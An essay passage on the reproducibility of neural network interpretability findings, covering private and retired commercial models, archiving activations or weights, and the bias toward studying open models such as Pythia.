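In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), replication means finding independent evidence for an earlier claim. Reproduction usually means repeating the same analysis on the same data. Reproduction is easier in neural network research than in almost any other field because researchers can copy the weights exactly. Judging by the failures that Bai and colleagues found, researchers often lose this advantage by leaving out a file or not stating the version of a package. Reproduction repeats any mistake in the original design, so it can't replace tests on new prompts, seeds and models.

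If a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders may be able to send it prompts, but they can't ablate a head or read an activation. Once the company retires the model, they can't even check its behaviour. King and colleagues describe a similar problem in fieldwork, where interviewees die or disappear and nobody can witness an event twice. They ask researchers to report their procedures in enough detail that others can follow the reasoning, even if they can't repeat the study. The problem also affects research on open models. Haklay and colleagues reached Claude through Anthropic's online service, so once that version is gone, others can still study GPT-2 small but can't repeat the test of the agent.

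Companies could make findings about a retired model easier to replicate by storing its activations on a fixed set of prompts. Later researchers could train new probes on those activations, but they could not repeat an ablation, because that requires running the model. To retest causal claims, they would need the weights, perhaps held by an outside archive.

Availability also affects which cases people study. King and colleagues give the example of early African sculptors, who often worked in wood. Most of their work decayed while stone carvings elsewhere survived, so some European scholars underestimated African art. Both teams that compared circuits across model sizes used Pythia, largely because its developers had published what the teams needed, including saved checkpoints and the training data. If small, open models have tidier circuits than large commercial ones, the published evidence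 will make circuits in general look tidier than they are. Companies with commercial models could test this without releasing any weights by running the same search on their own models and publishing how often it succeeds.
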